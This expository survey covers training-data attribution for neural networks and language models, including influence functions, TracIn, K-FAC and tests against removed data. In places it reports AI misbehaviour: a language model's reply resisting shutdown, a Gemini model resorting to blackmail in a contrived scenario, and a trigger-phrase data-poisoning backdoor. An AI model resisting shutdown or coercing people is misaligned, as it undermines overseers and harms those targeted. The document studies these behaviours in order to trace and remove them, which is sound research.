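Two attribution methods can rank the same training examples differently even if neither makes an error. For example, gradient similarity and influence functions both estimate the effect of giving an example more weight, but gradient similarity estimates it after one further training step, and influence functions estimate it after training to a new minimum. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such differences are a more fundamental source of disagreement than the approximation errors that people usually blame.

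### Three choices behind every score

An attribution score, in Li and colleagues' framework, depends on three choices. The behaviour is the measurement $\phi$ on the query, such as its loss or the score of one class. The intervention is the change to the data, such as removing an example or giving it extra weight. The response rule determines how the model reacts, for example by retraining or by taking one gradient step. If these choices lead from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ to new parameters $\theta_k$ for example $k$, its influence is

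$$\mathbb E\big[\phi(\theta_k)-\phi(\hat\theta)\big],$$

averaged over any randomness in training. Here is how Li and colleagues classify the main methods.

| Method | Behaviour | Change to the data | Response of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output of a linear layer | Add a loss that rewards a higher output on the example | One gradient step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Extra weight | One gradient step |
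| Path-based scores | Query loss | Extra weight | Effects accumulated over the training run |
| Influence functions | Query loss | Infinitesimal extra weight | Move to the new minimum nearby |
| Leave-one-out | Any | Removal | Retraining |

The similarity score in the first row involves no training, but it still corresponds to a counterfactual question. Suppose the model's output is $w^\top u(x)$, where the features $u(x)$ are fixed. One gradient step that raises the output on $x_k$ adds $\eta\,u(x_k)$ to $w$, and so changes the output on the query by $\eta\,u(x_{\text{query}})^\top u(x_k)$. Feature similarity is therefore exactly the effect of this step, up to the factor $\eta$. The question is an odd one, because real training raises or lowers an output depending on the label.

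TracIn, the simplest path-based score, fits the framework less well because it divides up a past change instead of predicting the result of retraining. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) describes it as assigning credit rather than estimating a counterfactual. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) excludes it from the methods it classes as counterfactual for a similar reason.

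When a model generates its own later training data, the response rule must also specify whether those data change. Rege (2026) proves in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that knowing an example's effect for every possible fixed sequence of later data does not, in general, determine its effect when the altered model collects new data. In one case Rege gives, a game of repeated choices with uncertain rewards, the two effects have opposite signs.

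### The shared formula

Most of these scores have the same structure. Write $J_x$ for the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on $x$ with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)=J_{x_k}^\top s_k,\qquad \nabla\phi(\hat\theta)=J_q^\top s_q .$$

The training signal $s_k$ is the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the model's outputs, and the query signal $s_q$ is the same derivative for the measurement. Now give the example a small extra weight $\alpha$. If the parameters respond at the rate $-R\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\hat\theta)$, where the matrix $R$ depends on the response rule, then

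$$\frac{d\phi}{d\alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha=0}=-\,s_q^\top\,\big(J_q\,R\,J_{x_k}^\top\big)\,s_k .$$

The score is thus the product of a query signal, an interaction between query and example, and a training signal. Gradient similarity uses $R=\eta I$, and influence functions use $R=H^{-1}$. TracIn sums such products over several checkpoints.

Changing $R$ can reverse the ranking of two examples. Suppose the measurement depends equally on two parameters, and the objective has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Example A has a gradient of 10 along the first parameter only, and example B has a gradient of 1 along the second only. After one gradient step, A has ten times the effect of B. At the new minimum, A's effect is $10/100=0.1$ and B's is $1/1=1$, so B has ten times the effect of A.

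The query signal $s_q$ depends on the choice of behaviour. In a classifier, the signal for the loss is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class, so it involves every class. The signal for the correct class's score is 1 at that class and 0 elsewhere. The hard margin is the correct class's score minus that of the highest-scoring other class, so its signal also has a $-1$ at that other class.

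Feature similarity drops both the training signal and the query signal and keeps only an interaction, so it can't distinguish a correct label from a wrong one. Li and colleagues tested the effect of restoring the signals. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions, 500 with wrong answers and 500 with explanations taken from other questions. They scored each ranking by its average precision at finding the wrong answers, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one. Similarity alone scored 0.100, and similarity with both signals scored 0.984. Neither signal was enough by itself, and the combination reached only 0.320 with features from the last layer. For wrong labels in a collection of photographs, adding the training signal raised average precision from 0.218 to 0.337, and adding the query signal did not improve it further.

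Other methods alter the training signal. As in logistic regression, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$, so words that a language model predicts with near certainty add almost nothing to the score, even if they state the fact in question. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the factor by taking the gradient of $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In one case this moved a document that taught the fact from 582nd of 1,000 to first. The model was not trained on this loss, so the new score doesn't estimate the effect of giving the document more weight in the actual training. Even so, it did better on a separate benchmark that tests attributions by retraining.

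### Exact rankings that disagree

Li and colleagues tested the three choices on logistic regression with weight decay, for which they could compute the answers almost exactly. They trained the model on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and ranked 1,000 of those images for each of 1,000 queries, varying one choice at a time. They repeated the test on a small CIFAR-10 network, where the objective is not convex. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

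| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query loss, soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Query loss, hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behaviour | Query loss, class score | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Change to the data | Removal, extra weight $\alpha=0.001$ | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Change to the data | Removal, extra weight $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.771 | 0.060 |
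| Response | One step, five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Response | One step, inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

When each change leads to a single model, the soft margin and the loss rank the resulting models in the same order, because each is a monotone function of the other. Averaging over random training runs can break this match, because the average of transformed values isn't generally the transformed average. Ranking by the class score instead of the loss reverses the order of almost 30% of pairs.

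For the logistic regression, removing an example and giving it a small extra weight produce similar rankings. If the objective is an average over the 20,000 images, $\alpha=0.1$ is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies of an image, so it is not surprising that this ranking differs more. The near-zero figures for the CIFAR-10 network are harder to interpret, because the two effects also had opposite signs for about nine in ten examples. The signs probably differed because the network had not reached a minimum. Further optimisation would then change the query loss in the same direction after either intervention, and reversing the sign for removals would make the effects look opposite.

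The one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings are almost unrelated overall, but for the logistic regression they shared 38% of their top 5% of examples, compared with 5% expected by chance. People who look only at the highest-ranked examples might miss the disagreement. Part of the disagreement may be approximation error, because the inverse-Hessian score is a damped derivative, not an exact answer.

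To measure that error separately, Li and colleagues kept all three choices fixed and compared each first-order estimate with the exact answer it approximates. For one gradient step, agreement on the loss and the hard margin fell as the step grew, but agreement on the class score, which is linear in the parameters in logistic regression, stayed high. For re-optimisation, agreement fell as the extra weight grew. When two methods disagree, both can be right if their choices differ, but if they share all three choices, at least one is inaccurate.

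### Choosing the behaviour in practice

Query loss is the behaviour usually attributed, but often not the best choice. Li and colleagues trained an image network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of them mislabelled, and ranked the photographs by their estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 correctly labelled ones. With TracIn, 54% of the top tenth were mislabelled when the behaviour was the loss, and 83% when it was the correct class's score. With an influence-function method, switching from the loss to the class score lowered the share from 65% to 49%, while switching to the hard margin raised it to 78%. Removing TracIn's top tenth and retraining improved test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the class score and 1.1 with the loss. The best behaviour depended on the method, so finding it requires either some examples known to be mislabelled or a retraining test.

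In a second experiment on Qwen3-8B, 500 of the 5,000 training questions taught the model to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The attack worked on 80.9% of the test questions that had both the phrase and the context. Removing the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest for the wrong answer's score reduced this to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% from removing all the poisoned examples. When the behaviour was instead the loss on the explanation before the answer, the attack still worked 79.5% of the time after the 500 top-ranked examples were removed. None of the gradient-based methods was effective for any choice of behaviour when the queries lacked the phrase or the measurement was of the correct answer.

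### When only the final model is available

Many people who want to explain a model have downloaded it and can't repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider someone who has the final parameters $\theta^f$ and the training data, but no checkpoints or training code. They argue that this person can't measure what an example contributed during training, and should ask instead how sensitive the finished model is to it. Their reference answer comes from further training:

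$$a_k=\mathbb E_\xi\big[\phi(\theta^f+\Delta_{-k})-\phi(\theta^f+\Delta)\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters after more training on all the data, and $\Delta_{-k}$ is the change after more training without example $k$. The subtraction removes the effect of training for longer, and the average over $\xi$ removes chance effects such as data order.

Sensitivity and contribution can differ completely. In the earlier two-parameter model, example A sets $\theta_1$ to 1 and example B sets $\theta_2$ to 0. If we delete A and continue training, $\theta_1$ stays at 1 because B does not affect it, so the sensitivity to A is zero. If we retrain from scratch without A, $\theta_1$ keeps its random initial value.

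Wei and colleagues show that familiar attribution methods approximate the effect of further training. If the parameters move only a little, a first-order expansion of the training loss gives gradient similarity, and a second-order expansion gives damped influence functions. For a model that has not reached a minimum, the second-order formula has an extra term that existing methods leave out. This term is the Hessian of the example's own loss times the parameter change that further training on all the data would cause.

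One study tested eight methods on four tables of numerical data, CIFAR-10 and a set of film-review sentences. For each dataset, it left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged 100 runs of further training. On some datasets, gradient similarity agreed well with these averaged results at first, but the agreement declined as training continued. Most influence-function methods were steadier but never agreed as closely as gradient similarity did at its best. This pattern makes sense because after very few steps the parameters have moved almost straight along the gradient, and curvature matters only later.

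Agreement was much weaker on the images and sentences. Averaging over more runs improved agreement, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20 runs. The reference is a harder test than the proximal objective that Bae and colleagues designed to match influence functions, because it uses ordinary training. It also does not specify how long the further training should last, and that choice affects which method looks best.

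### Measuring a concept inside the model

A user may want to know why a model flatters people or gives malicious advice, rather than why it wrote one particular sentence. The loss on a sentence also depends on its topic and wording, so influence functions can return examples that share only those. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with

$$\phi(\theta)=v^\top a(x;\theta),$$

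where $a$ is the list of activations in one layer and $v$ is a direction that represents the concept, for example one that separates malicious from ordinary answers. In the shared formula, with the activations in place of the outputs, the query signal is simply $v$.

They then simplify the score in stages. Replacing the whole interaction with the identity matrix leaves $v^\top\nabla_a\ell(z_k)$. The next version replaces the gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer. The last version omits the model's own answer and keeps only $v^\top a(x_k,y_k)$, which measures how strongly the example expresses the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method, not counting the inverse Hessian. But it gives high scores even to text the model would already write and so would learn little from.

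Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets that can make a model malicious on unrelated topics. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmful. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model rate the answers. On every dataset, the full concept method reduced malice more than influence functions did. The versions that needed less compute worked well when the training topic was close to the test questions, but were unreliable for mathematics problems containing mistakes. On three of the four datasets, scores from the concept method and influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both used the same approximation of the Hessian.

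The measurement can also concern a single component of a model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the training data behind induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has occurred earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. In models with 14 to 160 million parameters, these heads formed later when high-influence examples, at most 10% of the data, were ignored, and sooner when those examples were repeated. Ignoring or repeating random examples had no such effect. The heads eventually became about equally strong in all cases, so the selected examples affected when the heads formed but were not necessary for them to form.

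### Support and cause

A source can support a model's output without having caused it. Worledge and colleagues call attribution to supporting sources corroborative and attribution to causal sources contributive. A corroborative source states or implies the output, and it remains valid if a different model produces the same words. Only a contributive source has to be in the training data, and testing for one means asking what a model trained without it would do.

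Most attribution methods measure only the change in loss, which can be large even when the meaning of the answer stays the same. Suppose a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If training without a source makes the model answer "3,475,000 metres", the loss on the original wording may have changed a lot, but the claim is the same. If the answer becomes "at least 3,000 kilometres", the claim is less precise, so the source contributed to the claim itself.

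Resemblance is weaker than either kind of attribution. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for exact matches with a model's answer. They warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A matching phrase may come from a document that goes on to deny the claim, and the same phrase may occur in many other documents. Dai and Gifford found a similar problem with images. A generated picture often had the same closest match even after they had removed that match's influence.

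Experiments also show that the passages that state a fact are not always the training examples that most affect the model's prediction. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), the keyword search method BM25 was much better than the gradient method TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was more than 2.5 times as good at finding examples that changed the model's prediction. A passage that states a well-known fact may have little effect because the model has already learned the fact from hundreds of others.

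### Debugging, credit and audit

For debugging, the best counterfactual is the repair one intends to make. Someone who plans to retrain needs the average effect of removing the data over new runs, while someone who plans to fine-tune the existing model needs that model's sensitivity to the data. Worledge and colleagues argue that debugging a language model requires finding text that supports the output as well as text that causes it, because removing influential but unrelated text may not change the output. Applied strictly, though, this requirement would exclude some real causes. For example, the faulty mathematics in Kowal and colleagues' tests doesn't resemble malicious advice, but training on it can make a model malicious.

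An attribution used to pay authors must identify causes. Worledge and colleagues add that the method must find all the major contributors and give consistent results when repeated. Consistency is difficult to achieve, since Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between rankings of text blocks from different training runs. The parties would also have to agree on the behaviour, the intervention and the response rule before anyone computed the payment shares, because each choice can favour different authors.

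An audit for memorised text requires both an exact match and evidence that the matching document, together with any near-copies, influenced the output. For requests to delete personal data, Worledge and colleagues suggest that if none of the deleted data is identified as a contributing source, this could indicate that the model no longer depends on it. A sensitivity score can't establish that independence. In the two-parameter model, the sensitivity to example A is zero, yet $\theta_1$ still has the value it learned from A.

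## Tests of tracing on language models

Influence scores are hard to compute for a large language model, and even harder to check. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Its training mix contains 6 trillion tokens in about 1.26 billion distinct documents. The model's Hessian would have $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, and storing one full gradient per document would take about 18 million terabytes at two bytes per number. Retraining a model of this size once for each omitted document is infeasible, so researchers approximate the scores and test them in other ways.

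### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

Iterative methods can multiply a query's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, or of its damped Gauss–Newton replacement, without forming the matrix. But each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often require thousands of iterations. Other methods need less computation because they simplify the matrix.

Gradient similarity omits the matrix and compares the gradients directly. This can reverse the ranking of two examples, as in the earlier case with curvatures of 100 and 1.

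TrackStar, the method from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, uses correlations between gradients instead of curvature. It compresses each gradient $g$ to a short vector $\hat g$ by random projection, as TRAK does. If each vector had 16,000 numbers, the vectors for all 1.26 billion documents would fit in about 40 terabytes. TrackStar then averages $\hat g\hat g^\top$ over many texts and uses the inverse of this matrix to give less weight to directions that many gradients share. The average includes the queries' gradients, which keeps features common to all the queries from dominating the scores.

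K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Gauss–Newton Hessian itself. It ignores interactions between layers and handles each layer's weight matrix separately. If $a$ is the layer's input and $s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, the gradient for the weights is $sa^\top$. The curvature then consists of averages of products of two such entries, which K-FAC splits into two factors:

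$$\mathbb E[s_ia_j\,s_ka_l]\approx\mathbb E[s_is_k]\;\mathbb E[a_ja_l].$$

Let $S=\mathbb E[ss^\top]$ and $A=\mathbb E[aa^\top]$. If $V$ is the query's gradient for this layer, multiplying it by the inverse curvature gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full block of the Hessian would have $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million.

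K-FAC computes $s$ using next tokens sampled from the model's predictions, because the average then matches the Gauss–Newton Hessian. TrackStar uses the actual next tokens, so its matrix only loosely approximates the curvature.

Splitting the average causes errors when the size of $a$ is related to the size of $s$. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and half of the tokens give $a=1$ and $s=3$ while the other half give $a=3$ and $s=1$. The average squared gradient is 9, but K-FAC multiplies the averages of $a^2$ and $s^2$, which are both 5, and gets 25. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but takes another pass over the data to measure the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct value of 9 in this example.

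### Influential text in models up to 52 billion parameters

In the 2023 paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest networks previously analysed this way were image models with 300 million parameters. To limit the number of training gradients they had to compute, they either shared one pass over the data among dozens of queries or first used a keyword filter to choose candidate texts.

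One query was an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts all shared short strings of words with the reply but had little or no connection to its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, and another about an Israeli government that had lost its majority. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. The next described a man close to death in a desert.

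The larger models showed a similar shift from shared wording to shared ideas in programming, mathematics, role-play and text in other languages. On average, influence was spread about evenly over the layers. The middle layers produced the most abstract matches, while layers near the input and output produced matches closer to the wording. A few texts had far more influence than the rest, but the total influence came from many texts, which suggests that typical answers do not come from memorising a handful of them.

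Word order had a surprisingly large effect. A training text had much influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell to nearly zero. The training objective may explain this, since a text with the answer phrases first trains the model to predict the prompt phrases from the answer phrases.

Grosse and colleagues checked their calculations against the proximal objective rather than against retraining, and they expected the scores to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits. The scores covered only some of the model's layers and a fraction of the pretraining data. They also came from the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply about shutdown. The Hal scene is therefore a plausible source for the reply, but its rank does not show that the model would have answered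 differently without it.

### Facts, reasoning and keyword search

When a model states a fact, we can at least look for that fact in the highest-ranked texts. Ruis and colleagues did this in 2025 with EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that texts supporting the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

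Ruis and colleagues found that in simple mathematical reasoning, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same type. The most influential documents often demonstrated a procedure with formulas or code. By contrast, answers to different factual questions mostly relied on different documents. This fits the idea that the models had learned general procedures, though the evidence again consists of influence rankings.

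Keyword search has often been better than gradient methods at finding supporting text. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* describes an experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on facts it did not already know. The keyword method BM25 then found the supporting examples more reliably than TracIn or a search by text embeddings. Chang and colleagues also found BM25 better than their own method, TrackStar, at locating statements of a fact, but worse at finding texts that changed the prediction.

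They measured that change by taking one further training step on each retrieved text. This shows what the text adds to a finished model, but not what the model would lack if the text had been missing from the start. Testing that requires training text that the model is known to have depended on.

### Removing a grammatical pattern and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence with that property that their filters could find. They trained one model on all the data and another on the remainder, and kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly. Then they checked whether attribution on the first model picked out the sentences withheld from the second.

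The models were versions of GPT-2 trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The table shows the percentage of pairs passed for two of the four patterns, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training tokens | Words like "anymore": all data | Same, pattern removed | Order of words in questions: all data | Same, pattern removed |
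|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34.0 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 12.6 |
| 130 million | 41.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 73.0 | 46.0 | 39.3 | 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 86.0 | 54.0 | 58.7 | 44.5 |

At the largest size, removal lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points on the first pattern and 14 on the second. Removal mattered much less for reflexive pronouns in the smallest models. With 68 million tokens, removing the reflexive sentences raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%.

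This makes the choice of test questions less reliable than it seems. The two models also saw their data in different orders, so some answers will differ by chance. If the two smallest models' answers were independent, about 22% of the reflexive questions would count as depending on the removed text, even though removing it had done no harm overall. Sindlinger and colleagues tried other definitions of learning and reached much the same conclusions.

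For the attribution test, they sampled 5 million training sentences. They scaled the gradients to length 1 after the curvature correction, so the scores could rank sentences but not predict the size of an effect. For each question, they ranked the sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the removed property. The results below are for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

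| Property | Test pair | Best attribution method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 30% | 100% |
| Words like "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Order of words in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |

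K-FAC did best on all four patterns and gradient similarity did worst. In a smaller test, the extra pass for EK-FAC made almost no difference, averaging 56.1% compared with 55.9% for K-FAC. How the correction was applied had more effect on the order of individual sentences. Batching the queries, as Grosse and colleagues had done, produced scores with a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other versions. Yet its share of relevant sentences in the top ten was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best version, so different rankings can be about equally good at finding a type of text.

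The amount of training data made only a modest difference for three of the patterns. For reflexive pronouns, the scores were more precise at identifying the removed text when the model had been trained on less data. The smallest models had gained little or nothing overall from that text, so the higher precision may partly reflect resemblance between sentences.

Sentences without the exact property were often related to it. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could also help with "the boy hurt himself", because it links a masculine pronoun to the same noun. Counting only exact matches may therefore understate how much relevant text the method finds. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these related sentences, so it is uncertain whether the sentences contributed.

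In ordinary use, nobody supplies an incorrect version of the model's output for comparison. Ranking training examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers and questions, but comparing the correct and incorrect sentences was essential for reflexives and words like "anymore".

### Facts are harder to remove

Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the test with facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They used only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the correct answer first for all three wordings of the question.

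| Training text | Facts tested | Known by the full model | Known by the full model but not after removal | Best share of relevant text in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, 5.6 billion tokens | 601 | 18.8% | 52 facts | 35% |
| Wikipedia, 4.8 billion tokens | 3,221 | 20.5% | 261 facts | 26% |

The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model still got about 400 of those right. The filter may have missed unusual forms of a name, and some correct answers may have come from related facts or from which answers are common. The filtered model also got about 160 facts right that the full model got wrong. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can make Prague the most likely answer for the capital of the Czech Republic by removing a strong competing answer.

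TrackStar found the most relevant text for facts, with K-FAC close behind. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 19% of the sentences contained both names in the fact, and 66% contained just one. Fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date, made up 22% and overlapped with these groups. Scaling every gradient to length 1 probably favours such fragments, because a single name makes up most of a very short text.

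The scores are low partly because the definition of success was strict. A sentence counted as relevant only if it contained both names, but the filter had also removed sentences that contained just one of them, if that name was not very common. Some of the apparent misses were therefore among the removed sentences.

BM25 did worse than the best attribution method on facts when ranked by the difference between its scores for the correct and incorrect sentences, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. The two sentences differed only in the answer, so subtracting the scores amounted to searching for the answer's name alone. BM25 improved substantially when the query was the correct sentence, without the subtraction.

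These experiments test attribution against text that the researchers actually removed, which the studies of larger models did not do. But the researchers removed a whole type of text at once, so the experiments can't show whether deleting the ten highest-ranked sentences would change an answer. Each model was also trained only once, and even the largest is far smaller than current models.

### Adding up scores over regions of a corpus

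Since the scores of single documents are noisy, Matlin and colleagues averaged them over 576 regions of OLMo 3's training data, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region, which gave 5.68 million documents, about 0.45% of the total. They used TrackStar to score each sampled document's influence on four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge requires scientific reasoning. The other two tests are parts of the exam collection MMLU, one on the social sciences and one on the natural sciences, technology and mathematics.

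Matlin and colleagues report that SocialIQA's influence scores across the 576 regions correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.22) with those for the other three tests, which correlated much more strongly with one another. Documentation strongly supported the other three tests, while literature and social life supported only SocialIQA. The most extreme region, which combined literature with customer support, was 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA and below average for the other tests.

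The largest region was more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but each filled region contributed the same number of documents to the sample. A rare kind of text could therefore have the highest average score per document and still account for little of what the model learned. The calculation also combined gradients for the test questions from the instruction-tuned model with gradients for the documents from the base model, so the scores are not derivatives at any single set of parameters.

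To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning, which trains an existing model to do worse on chosen documents. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones, using three random seeds. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the influential documents.

| Test | Median extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
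|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores passed clearly only for SocialIQA. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage.

Unlearning is also an easier test for a tracing method to pass than retraining. A document scores highly when its gradient resembles the gradient of the test questions, so raising the loss on that document will tend to raise the loss on the questions too, whether or not the model originally learned the ability from it. The results are therefore evidence about the finished model's sensitivity, but they don't show what a model trained without those documents could do.

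Matlin and colleagues later ran the analysis on two other open models with 7 billion parameters. Unlearning again had selective effects, but the high scores were in different regions, so the map for OLMo 3 does not apply to models trained on other data. The original analysis took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

### Traits passed on by distillation

Attribution is easier when the responsible documents explicitly show the behaviour. For example, some of the preference pairs behind OLMo 2's harmful compliance marked a harmful answer as preferred. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, also found a way to discover such behaviours without naming them in advance, by clustering the similarities between the model's behaviours and its training examples.

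For other behaviours, removing the obvious examples has little effect. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee filtered OLMo's fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Most of the behaviours they targeted hardly changed, including its use of bold text, its liberal lean and its habit of telling people their feelings are valid.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can pass on traits that no single answer displays. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini whose training had stopped after supervised fine-tuning. The model sometimes got confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. They traced both traits largely to the teacher. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed the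 traits, but dropping those prompts did not.

Dropping a prompt only removes an example, while switching the teacher also adds a new one, which can pull the model away from the trait. Removing a point and changing its label differed in the same way in the three-point regression. So the success of switching doesn't show that the original answers to those prompts were the main source of the trait.

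A trait can be obvious in a dataset but almost invisible in its individual examples. Suppose that each of 10,000 answers pushes the model towards the trait by 0.05 on average, with independent, normally distributed variation of standard deviation 1. The total push averages 500, with a standard deviation of 100, so the dataset has a clear effect. But if we compare one of these answers with an otherwise similar answer that has no average push, the first has the larger push only 51.4% of the time, even if we measure both exactly. With exact measurements, deleting the 200 answers with the largest pushes would still remove about 490 of the total, while deleting 200 at random would remove only about 10. But a filter that can't measure such small pushes accurately may do little better than random deletion.

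Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied this problem in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), using data from Phantom Transfer, an earlier experiment with both poisoned and clean sets of teacher answers. Their method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait without being given a description of it. Because the trait was planted, the result can be checked against a known answer. Developers whose model inherits an unwanted trait from a teacher usually have no such answer, and they may not have a clean version of the data either.
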